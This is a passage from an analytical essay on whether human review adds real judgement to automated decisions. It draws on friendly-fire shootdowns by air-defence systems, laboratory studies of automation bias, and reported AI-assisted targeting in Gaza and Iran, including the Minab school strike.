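The carrier's officers supervised Gettysburg through "command by negation", in which a subordinate acts freely unless a superior objects. In the terms used for automated systems, the carrier's officers were "on the loop" and the cruiser's crew were "in the loop". According to Air Force Times, the officer responsible on the carrier gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser fired its second missile about 40 seconds after the first, so an immediate order might have stopped the second launch.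 It would have been too late for the first jet unless the cruiser could break off a missile already in flight.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives more detail in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. In his account, one operator on Gettysburg had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. The ship then reduced its radar for the helicopter, and when the jet reappeared, an operator labelled it a missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but the report, sent by pressing a button, got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

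Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy published its findings, so these details are less certain. If he is right, three people identified the jet correctly. He also says that Gettysburg's missile system would not fire at a target with a valid Mode 5 reply. This automatic veto was sensible, but it depended on the same replies that the computer was failing to pass on.

The division of work made a quiet warning easier to miss. Controllers on the carrier managed the fighters, while Gettysburg's crew managed the missiles. Shukla argues that the two jobs had become so separate that the group needed either regular practice together or very clear procedures, and it had neither. A planned ten-day exercise had been shortened to two days.

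The Navy's investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong, given "the totality of information available" to him, and that his team could not help him recover his awareness of the situation. Much of that information was available only in the sense that somebody on his ship or the carrier had it. It is fair to judge a commander on all of that information, because part of the job is making sure that subordinates report what they know, but the phrase is misleading as a description of what he knew when he fired.

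### Misread, undelivered or unknown

Most of these shootdowns involved more than one missing fact, so it is more useful to sort the facts than the incidents.

| Fact that could have prevented the shot | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Flight 655 was climbing | **Misread:** Aegis had it, and the crew reported the opposite |
| Flight 655 was on the schedule | **Misread:** a sailor looked and missed it |
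| Other units' picture of the air around the Tornado | **Undelivered:** the battery lacked the equipment to receive it |
| The Patriot batteries were in automatic mode | **Undelivered or forgotten:** the director did not have it in mind |
| Gettysburg's IFF was failing | **Undelivered:** the new watch did not know |
| The F/A-18Fs were landing | **Undelivered:** people on the carrier knew |
| The Tornado's IFF was broken | **Unknown:** neither the aircrew nor the battery had noticed |
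| The ballistic missile of 2003 was a false track | **Unknown** before launch |
| The radar that tracked Flight 752 was misaligned | **Unknown**, in Iran's account |

The most common entry is undelivered information, where someone else had independent information that did not reach the person deciding whether to fire. Gettysburg's captain had the formal authority of a decider, but if he heard only the label "missile", he was in effect an actuator, because a relay connected to that label would also have fired.

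The information that fails to reach a crew can also be about its own equipment. Eyer writes that the Navy's engineers supplied Gettysburg with software they knew was faulty and did not tell the crew what the faults were. A senior officer told TWZ that the IFF problem affected other warships too. If Eyer is right, the crew never received information that might have made them doubt that a track with no IFF reply was hostile.

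An operator can allow for the possibility that something is wrong even when nobody knows that it is. A crew that knew how often Mode 4 sets break might have waited for more evidence about the Tornado, even without knowing that its set was broken. Waiting requires time and a rule that permits it. Crowe's defence of Rogers assumed a rule that favours firing, and Eyer describes a similar one in the Red Sea, where Gettysburg's task was to destroy anything that her crew could not positively identify as friendly. Under such rules, an equipment failure leads to a shot unless someone intervenes.

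Hindsight affects the sorting because once investigators know that an aircraft was friendly, they can look for every sign of it, and the signs of an attack look weaker than they did at the time. Some of the "multiple data points" in the Gettysburg case may have been as hard to notice as the evidence that the Patriot director missed.

Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E jets in March 2026. To place the case in one of the three groups, investigators would have to establish what the Kuwaiti crews saw, what others had told them, and whether the jets' identification equipment was working.

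### Has human control become meaningless?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that such failures are part of a longer trend. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. In their view, the gradual transfer of tasks to machines has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator now mostly watches, but has to understand and correct a very fast system when it goes wrong.

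Bode and Watts call human control "meaningless" in two senses. In a particular engagement, the speed, complexity or demands of the job may leave the operator unable to deliberate. Over time, people also come to expect operators to have less control. Governments never formally agreed to this, but Bode and Watts think that at least 89 militaries have helped to make this reduced control a norm by using air defence systems, and that the norm undermines negotiations over new autonomous weapons. For example, if one diplomat asked for a treaty to require meaningful human control, another could point out that air defence has always operated with less.

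They propose three conditions for meaningful control of an engagement. The operator must understand how the system works and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's choices rather than over-trust them. They add that the operator should be able to abort the attack. The director who readied the Patriot launchers failed the first condition, at least at that moment. The Gettysburg's crew failed the first two, since they did not know about the IFF fault or the returning jets.

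Hawley's experience supports much of this. He writes that American policy has long required "positive human control" of systems such as Patriot, but that nobody clearly defined the term, and in practice officials were satisfied if a person was at the console. An Army general described the problem to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that training alone can solve it, because people are bad at watching a reliable machine for long periods and then taking over at once.

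Vincennes fits the argument less well, because the crew misread correct altitude data rather than deferring to a faulty machine. Relying more on that data would have helped. One could still argue that the speed and complexity of the work left them unable to exercise proper control, but then "meaningless control" covers both too much trust in a machine and too little attention to it, which need different explanations.

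The human role has sometimes expanded. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added a badly designed human step before launch. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force required approval for every Patriot shot, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. The Army also began to teach crews how to question the system's labels. Bode and Watts acknowledge some changes in operating practice but say these did not lead to a deeper reconsideration. Hawley partly agrees, because training did not become much longer and the same kinds of errors still occurred in operational tests.

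The Navy's response to Gettysburg can support either side. Its investigators held the captain to a demanding standard of judgement, which suggests that the Navy did not consider a passive operator acceptable. But the Navy had sent him to sea with faulty identification systems and a crew that had barely trained with the carrier. It expected human control without providing the conditions for it, which is close to what Bode and Watts mean by an impossible role. Eyer similarly complains that blaming a single captain lets everyone else avoid questions about the ship's software and training.

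### The shots that nobody fired

All of this evidence is likely to be skewed towards shootdowns, because governments investigate them but have much less reason to investigate cases where an operator saw a "hostile" label, remembered the flight plan and did not fire.

Shootdown investigations alone cannot show how often crews hold fire on friendly aircraft mislabelled as hostile. For example, one navy's crews might encounter 1,000 such aircraft and hold fire on 995, while another's encounter five and shoot down all five. Each navy would have five investigations describing an operator who accepted a false label. The files could look identical, even though crews in the first navy prevented 99.5 per cent of the possible shootdowns.

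Patriot's record in 2003 has the same gap. Hawley reports eleven engagements but not how many friendly aircraft the system mislabelled and crews left alone. Without that number, two wrong shots out of eleven is some evidence of how reliable Patriot's shots were, but very little evidence of how often its operators caught a mistake. He also mentions friendly-fire "close calls" in 1991, when Patriot misclassified aircraft in automatic mode, but only as anecdotes. In those cases, somebody may have intervened in time, or the system may have corrected itself.

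When operators correctly hold back, evidence of it tends to survive by chance. The Gettysburg's crew targeted a third jet that night but did not fire at it, and this became public because they had fired at two others. Petrov kept no log on the night of his false alarm.

Bode and Watts chose case studies of systems that had failed, so their cases are good evidence about how human control fails but poor evidence about how often it fails or whether operators have become less effective over the decades. A single case is still enough to refute the claim that a person in the loop will always catch an error. The choice of cases matters less for the argument about norms, because official rules, training courses and console design can show what militaries expect of operators even when nothing goes wrong.

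The missing records may also include operators' errors, such as holding fire on a real attacker that then misses or turns away. Measuring what operators add would require counting all the labels they saw, including those they rightly accepted and those they wrongly rejected. Armed forces could do some of this in exercises, where the organisers know which aircraft are friendly. Psychologists do it in the laboratory, where they can deliberately make the machine give wrong answers and see who notices.

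## Do people use their own information when a machine advises them?

Researchers running a laboratory experiment know the right answer every time, unlike those conducting a shootdown inquiry, so they can count how often people overrule a machine rightly or wrongly. Such experiments have found that some people trust their own weak information over advice from a much better machine, while others abandon a correct answer because a machine gives a different one.

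### Overruling a better machine

Douer and Meyer tested their responsibility score on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial, the student saw a rectangle and decided whether it represented a defective or an intact item. Four items in ten were defective, and these were longer on average, but the two groups overlapped in length. A coloured square showed a machine's classification, red for defective and green for intact. A correct answer earned one point, rejecting an intact item lost one, and accepting a defective item lost two.

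Douer and Meyer gave half the students a sensitivity (d′) of 1 and the other half 2.3 by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Every student did 100 trials with each of two machines, one with a sensitivity of 1 and one with 2.3. The first 50 trials with each machine were practice. After each trial, the screen showed whether the answer was right. In the table, "best" means what a perfectly rational student would have achieved.

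| Student's sensitivity | Machine's sensitivity | Best responsibility score | Measured score | Best joint sensitivity | Measured joint sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Students with weak information and a strong machine should have had a responsibility score of 12 per cent, but they averaged 46 per cent. Together, the students and the machine had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone. With balanced cut-offs, that means the students made about 16 mistakes per 100 items, instead of the 13 they would have made by ignoring the rectangle and copying the machine's square.

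The students overruled the machine too readily. A rational student with this machine would overrule a red square only if the rectangle was nearly two standard deviations shorter than the midpoint between the two groups, and a green square only if the rectangle was longer than the midpoint by the same amount. The students' average cut-off was about one standard deviation. Someone who used that cut-off would overrule the machine on about 10 items in every 100, and would be wrong about six of them. The rational student would overrule it on one or two items in every 100.

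By the substitution test, these students were deciders, but a relay connected to the machine would have made fewer mistakes.

Douer and Meyer conclude that the students overestimated their own ability. In questionnaires, though, the students rated the better machine more highly, and those with weak information rated their own ability lower than the others rated theirs. The students also judged fairly accurately how much they were contributing. They seem to have known that the machine was good and still overruled it too often. Boredom may have played a part, since the best strategy was to copy a coloured square almost every time.

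Students with good information of their own did gain from it. When the student and the machine each had a sensitivity of 2.3, their combined sensitivity was 2.6, which corresponds to about 10 mistakes per 100 items instead of the 13 that either would make alone. A rational student with the same machine would have made about 7, so the students achieved roughly half of the possible gain.

In the third row of the table, students with a sensitivity of 2.3 and a weak machine reached only 2.1. The machine's advice may have hurt them, but 2.3 is what a perfect judge of length could achieve, and the students may simply have judged lengths imperfectly. It is hard to tell which, because Douer and Meyer didn't test anyone without a machine.

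A second experiment, with 30 students, varied how the machine was set to weigh missed defects against false alarms. All the students had a sensitivity of 1, and both machines had 2.3. One machine was set to weigh the two errors as the students' points did. The other caught 99.6 per cent of defective items but also flagged 65 per cent of intact ones. Its red square meant only a 51 per cent chance of a defect, whereas its green square meant about a 99 per cent chance that the item was intact.

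With the first machine, the students' responsibility score averaged 43 per cent, again far above the best score of 12 per cent. With the second, they averaged 85 per cent, against a best score of 73 per cent. They treated its red squares almost perfectly, judging those items mostly for themselves, but they trusted its green squares too little. At their average cut-off, a student would overrule about one green square in seven, almost always wrongly. The joint sensitivity was 1.0, which a perfect judge of length could have reached without a machine.

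A warning system that raises many false alarms but almost never misses an attack poses the same problem. An officer has good reason to doubt its alarms but little reason to doubt the absence of one.

Across the two experiments, the best scores and the measured averages correlated at 0.98, so the model ranked the conditions almost perfectly. But it underestimated how much students with weak information would rely on themselves by more than 30 percentage points.

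### Giving up a correct answer

The opposite error is automation bias, which the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described in 1996 as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which the person acts on the machine's wrong advice.

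Much of the early research concerned pilots. To study a wider population, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

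In most rounds, respondents then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Respondents changed their answer after 23 per cent of recommendations. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It rose from 20 per cent among people with the least background to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot are better judges of it.

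The curve shows how readily people deferred, but not how often they were wrong to do so, because some switches corrected a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn provide some evidence on this for respondents who had done badly in practice. As these respondents' background in AI increased, the share of their switches from a wrong answer to a right one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

Most respondents also had very little information of their own. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. It is sensible for someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart to follow an adviser, unless they have reason to think the adviser is worse than a coin toss. Those who did well in practice deferred less. After AI advice, respondents with a perfect practice score switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got every practice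 aircraft wrong.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent. These figures are adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

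The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between them. The cadets' caution is encouraging, but their training may not explain it. They volunteered for the study, the two surveys were three years apart, and the comparison group came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the effect of training.

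Kahn and colleagues' other main result is that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is doubtful because they write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals match the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice. If they did count all of these rounds, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice. The rates for wrong advice would also be too low, because they would include rounds in which the person had already made the AI's mistake.

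### Knowledge that the machine lacks

Neither survey gave people information that the AI lacked, but Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong studied people who had such information. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers assisted by an algorithm, summarises their finding that people often blend their own judgement with the algorithm's, and so rely on the algorithm too much when their own insight is more valuable and too little when their insight is less valuable.

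An invented example shows how averaging the machine's estimate with one's own can produce both errors. A machine predicts that a supply convoy will take six hours. The duty officer knows that a bridge is closed, so the trip will take ten hours, but compromises on eight. The next day, the machine again predicts six hours and is right. The officer has only a vague feeling that the trip will take ten, but again says eight. Both estimates are two hours out. The officer should have ignored the machine on the first day and the feeling on the second.

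Douer and Meyer's students made a milder version of this mistake, adjusting to the machine in the right direction but not far enough. In their first experiment, the ideal gap between a student's cut-offs for red and green squares ranged from 0.7 standard deviations with a weak machine to 3.9 with a strong one. The students' actual gaps ranged from 0.7 to 2.0.

Radiologists are a more realistic test, because they have years of training and may know things about a patient that an image doesn't show. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays with the predictions of five AI models, using blood tests for heart problems as the right answer. For every model, the reports and the predictions each contained useful information that the other lacked.

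So the radiologists and the models could each have improved on the other. But the radiologists wrote their reports without advice from these models, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have combined that advice with their own judgment. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) cites an experiment with radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) for the idea that people may struggle to update their beliefs correctly when they see an AI prediction.

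Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people did receive the advice. Over 5,000 participants judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes (fakes made with AI). The researchers calculated how much a rational person could gain from each set of judgements, as a share of the most anyone could gain from all the available information. The share was about 65 per cent for the AI's predictions, 15 per cent for people's own judgements and 30 per cent for their judgements after AI advice.

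The advice doubled the value of people's judgements, but people lost more than half of the value in the AI's predictions when they revised them. People and the AI also missed different things. For example, people made less use of a useful clue, a flickering face, than the AI did.

Guo and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which the machine had the extra information. They asked 421 Americans to estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Participants saw six facts about each house, but two were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and had altered scales, so people could make little use of them. One AI used all six facts and the other used only the four that people understood. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that both were about equally accurate, with average errors of a little over 14 per cent.

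By their calculation, the first AI could reduce a rational person's error by 4.6 percentage points and the second by 2.0. In practice, the difference was much smaller. Participants' errors fell by 6.2 points with the first AI and 6.0 with the second. (These reductions can exceed the rational ones because the participants had used their own information poorly to begin with.)

An explanation that highlighted where the first AI could add information increased its benefit to 6.9 points, while a standard explanation made almost no difference. The same highlighting reduced the second AI's benefit to 5.3 points. Participants seem to have needed help to recognise what information the machine had that they lacked, and this help did no good when the machine had little to add.

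The influence of advice may also depend on how often people receive it. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants estimated risks with an algorithm that varied in how often it gave advice. The more often it advised them, the less each piece of advice influenced them, with a modest correlation of −0.29. Without advice, people put the risk at zero in 10.5 per cent of their predictions, which the algorithm never did. People who learned to imitate the algorithm would lose their advantage over it in cases where the risk really is zero.

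A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This does not show that people's information is worthless, because a team can do worse than its better member even when both have useful information.

### When both make the same mistakes

A rational person who knows how reliable a machine is can benefit from any useful information in its output that they don't already have. Byun and Wilder study the case where the person doesn't know how reliable it is. They call an improvement robust if it holds for every level of machine quality that the person considers possible.

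They find that the answer depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If the machine tends to guess too high when the person guesses too low, their errors are negatively correlated, and the person can always benefit by giving the machine's estimate a little weight. If their errors are positively correlated, a robust improvement requires

c < d × n

where c is the largest plausible covariance between their errors (a measure of how strongly they err together), d is the smallest plausible covariance between the machine's estimate and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error. If d is 0.5 and n is 0.2, the person gains for certain only if c is below 0.1. For a more accurate person, with an n of 0.1, the limit falls to 0.05. So the better the person already is, the less error the two can share before the machine stops being a safe addition.

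The same condition applies with the roles reversed. If designers don't know how good a system's operators will be, they can be more confident of a benefit when the operators and the machine make different mistakes.

Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, a language model OpenAI released in 2025. On ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, human and GPT-5 errors had a correlation of 0.963, and the robust method of combining the forecasts did not improve on a statistically corrected version of the human ones. For predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.216, and combining the forecasts reduced the squared error by about 3 per cent. When the researchers told the model to argue against the obvious answer, the correlation fell to −0.338 and the reduction grew to about 6 per cent.

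People and GPT-5 could have had quite different information and still produced the figure of 0.963. Suppose two forecasters with different evidence both give an event a 30 per cent chance. Both will be 70 points too low if it happens and 30 points too high if it doesn't. On yes-or-no questions that nobody can answer with confidence, errors are highly correlated because the outcome surprises everyone equally. A warning officer's question is usually whether an attack is real, so this measure would exaggerate how much information the officer and the machine share.

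### Why people err in both directions

The studies are easier to reconcile if people adjust their reliance on a machine too little for how much they and the machine each know. The same person may then rely too much on a machine in one task and too little in another. Several features of the task also seem to matter.

Douer and Meyer's students learned the right answer after every trial, so they saw each mistake the machine made. This may have made them too ready to overrule it. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents got feedback only during practice, before the adviser appeared, so they could not learn that its advice was unreliable and had to judge it by its description and their general opinion of AI. Feedback can also make people too trusting. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found more automation bias with machines that were always highly accurate than with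 machines whose accuracy varied.

The students could treat the rectangle and the square as separate evidence, because the machine judged each item independently. Real operators often can't tell whether a machine's output already reflects a fact, so they can easily count the fact twice or leave it out. The highlighted explanations in the house-price experiment partly addressed this problem and raised the benefit of the better-informed AI by about one percentage point.

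*Discretion in the Loop* cites Snyder and colleagues' finding that people rely more on algorithms when they have to decide quickly. The students had up to 30 seconds to look at a rectangle, while the survey respondents had at most 10. This fits the finding, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

Expertise seems to help people mainly by giving them information good enough to rely on when the machine disagrees. Students with good information came much closer to the ideal responsibility score than those with weak information and a strong machine, and survey respondents who were good at recognising aircraft deferred to the machine less often. Expertise may also help people recognise when their own information is too poor to rely on, but these studies offer little evidence of that.

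Some of the findings also reflect the technology of their time. Douer and Meyer published their experiments in 2019, using a machine that only showed a colour, and Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot. Attitudes to AI may have changed a lot since then, but the problem of combining two uncertain sources remains, and newer studies measure it better. Older studies often compared only the accuracy of person, machine and team, so their results could not show whether a team failed because neither member had useful information to add to the other's or because the team didn't use the information it had.

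### From students to air-defence crews

No participant in these experiments was in danger or could kill anyone by making a mistake. The students risked a few points and a small chance of a cash prize. The cadets, who were the closest to military operators, answered a survey that took about 12 minutes, for extra credit worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks.

Radiologists also resemble crews in being professionals whose mistakes can cost lives. But a radiologist can often ask for another scan, while a crew may have only seconds to decide. No one is trying to deceive the radiologist either, whereas an enemy may be jamming the crew's radar or flying in a way that imitates an airliner.

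The shootdowns don't support a simple rule that danger makes people defer to machines, since the Patriot crew accepted a false label while the Vincennes crew misreported correct data. Kahn and colleagues classify Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement. But the crew seem to have misunderstood the Aegis data rather than distrusted it, and experiments that offer clear advice on a screen don't reproduce that kind of mistake.

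These experiments also leave out most of the organisation around the operator. Each participant worked alone and already had whatever information the experiment provided. On Gettysburg, people who recognised the jets didn't get through to the captain. The bomber controller in 1980 had the information, but his instructions required him to act anyway. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams, which could test whether standing procedures make people trust an algorithm more than they should.

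The biggest difference between the students and an air defence crew may be how much practice they get at judging the machine. Each of Douer and Meyer's students saw 40 defective items with each machine and learned the truth about every one. If one track in a thousand were hostile, a crew would need to see about 40,000 tracks to encounter 40 attackers. Few crews will ever see that many, so they have to take the machine's reliability largely on trust. That makes them more like the survey respondents, who knew only that someone had tested the adviser.

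## Can a human decide when AI has assembled the evidence?

In most of the experiments, people could look at the rectangle, the aircraft or the video themselves, but someone reviewing targets or missile warnings may not be able to look at the original evidence. Newer decision-support systems combine data from many sensors, rank the possible threats and write a summary of the reasons, so the reviewer's evidence comes from the system under review. A reviewer who reads that evidence and agrees with the recommendation has mostly confirmed that the system's output is internally consistent.

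### What an approval is worth

An approval is evidence only if the reviewer would probably have refused a mistaken target. Suppose 90 per cent of the sites a system flags are genuine military targets, and a reviewer who reads only the system's summary approves 99 per cent of the genuine targets and 95 per cent of the mistaken ones. The reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that a target is genuine, initially 9 to 1, by 99/95, or about 1.04. This raises the probability from 90 to 90.4 per cent.

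Another reviewer has a separate source and approves 95 per cent of genuine targets but only 20 per cent of mistaken ones. This reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that a target is genuine by 4.75, raising the probability to 97.7 per cent.

A commander who sees only a signature can't tell which kind of approval it is. The NZ Herald reports a similar problem in Israel. A former senior military official said reports to the leadership did not show whether findings came from human analysts or from AI, which made the findings hard to evaluate. Two former military leaders also said an internal audit had found that some AI systems for processing Arabic misinterpreted slang. A commander who doesn't know that a finding came from such a system can't allow for its errors.

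### Inside a target file

In an invented example, a system recommends a strike on a warehouse, and the reviewer opens the file.

| Item in the file | Where it comes from | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| "Weapons store: 87%" | The model's inference | Nothing, without the evidence behind it |
| A paragraph of reasons | A language model's summary of the same evidence | Whether the argument makes sense, but not whether its facts are true |
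| A drone image with a box labelled "military truck" | A real image and the model's label | Whether the vehicle looks like a military truck |
| "Confirmed by three sources" | Three reports of one intercepted phone call | Whether the reports share an origin, if the file links to them |
| "Owner: enemy army" | A nine-year-old database entry, which the model also used | The date of the entry |

All five items agree, and a careless reviewer might double the odds of a weapons store for each of the last four. That would raise the probability from 87 to 99 per cent, even though the model has already used all the evidence behind those four items.

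The drone image is the most useful item. A reviewer who sees a water tanker in it has corrected the model's label, "military truck", even though both used the same picture. The reviewer's reading counts as independent information because the label leaves out most of what the image shows.

But reading the file carefully won't reveal what is missing from it, so five minutes spent checking other sources could be more useful than an hour spent on the file. If the file omits that the army sold the warehouse four years ago, the reviewer needs a recent satellite picture, someone who knows the town, or a web search that finds a furniture shop at that address.

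### Twenty seconds for each name

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is the best-known account of a review like this. The investigation drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described a program called Lavender that the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They said it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

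Lavender learned the characteristics of known members and looked for other people who shared them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests features for such a program, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones. According to the officers, Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets at its peak.

About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. The officers said the army then asked them to treat a selection more or less as an order, without requiring them to find out why the program had chosen someone or to read the raw intelligence. They did have to check that the person was a man, because the military wings have no women members. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did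 dozens a day. A separate step dealt with expected civilian deaths.

B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He added slightly more than that, since hearing a woman's voice could stop a strike. But he also said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and listening for a woman's voice would not have caught any of those.

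Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and 10 of those 100 were women. A reviewer who removed the women would raise the share of correct marks from 90 to 90.9 per cent, which voice-recognition software could also have done. When Lavender wrongly marked a man, this check could not catch the mistake, so the reviewer was only an actuator.

The investigation establishes that nobody required officers to open the raw intelligence, but not whether they could if they wanted to. Some facts were unavailable either way. B. said that early in the war officers couldn't really tell whether a family was at home.

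The 90 per cent figure is also weaker support than it looks. B. said that on days with too few targets, officers lowered the rating required for a strike. People with lower ratings are presumably less likely to be militants, so a result for one threshold is weak evidence for another. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition of a Hamas operative, they would have made the same mistake as the program.

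B. partly defended the program, saying that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. This is a fair objection to assuming that human judgement would have saved lives, because an angry reviewer might have approved even more targets. But it is a poor defence of the 20-second check, because the army could have given a calm analyst more time.

### The Israeli military's reply

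The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) says the claim that AI selects its targets is completely false. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It says an analyst must examine the evidence and identify each target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denies using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

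The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did during particular weeks. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the accounts partly consistent. It argues that Lavender's output could be a useful starting point if enough analysts then examined each name, but that collecting data is not the same as analysing it.

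The officers and the IDF contradict each other on other points. The officers say the army waived the independent examination, and the IDF says its rules don't permit this. The IDF's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by an Israeli data-science commander, which +972 Magazine obtained on video. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. He also said that people make the final decisions, and the magazine doesn't report that he named Lavender.

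*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. It remains unknown how many strikes followed a 20-second check, or how often analysts rejected a name. The officers' dates also don't quite match. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, but others said the approval to rely on Lavender came after about two weeks.

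### A thousand targets in a day

American forces used a different system, the Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the software company Palantir, in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what users see. AI models search drone and satellite images for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. In the same program, the user can select a box, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

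Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications. A reviewer could therefore get the label, the ranking and the legal argument from one program, much as in the warehouse file.

Public reports don't give the number of people who reviewed US targets in the war on Iran or how long they took. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These rates don't give the time for each review, because many people work at once and planners can prepare targets long before a war. Twenty reviewers on 12-hour shifts could spend about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and 200 reviewers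 could spend nearly two and a half hours. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss how Maven had performed.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI helps staff process data quickly and that humans keep the final decision. His statement establishes that humans had authority, but not what they knew when they used it.

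### The school at Minab

The clearest evidence about what reviewers saw comes from a mistaken strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on the first day of the war. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that walls separated the school from the base by 2017. Some American analysts noticed changes at the site in 2019, but they recorded the changes in a system that wasn't connected to the database.

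NDTV also says that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is odd, because commercial images from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. Perhaps the age is only approximate, or the images were too poor to show them.

As on the Gettysburg, the information existed but did not reach the people who needed it. Checking sources outside the file might have helped, since Military Times notes that the school had its own website. Civilian-protection staff might have checked, but the Los Angeles Times reports that the government had cut their units and that they never reviewed the site.

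Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. If both statements are true, some reviewers took the lack of a warning as reassurance even though nothing had checked for such faults.

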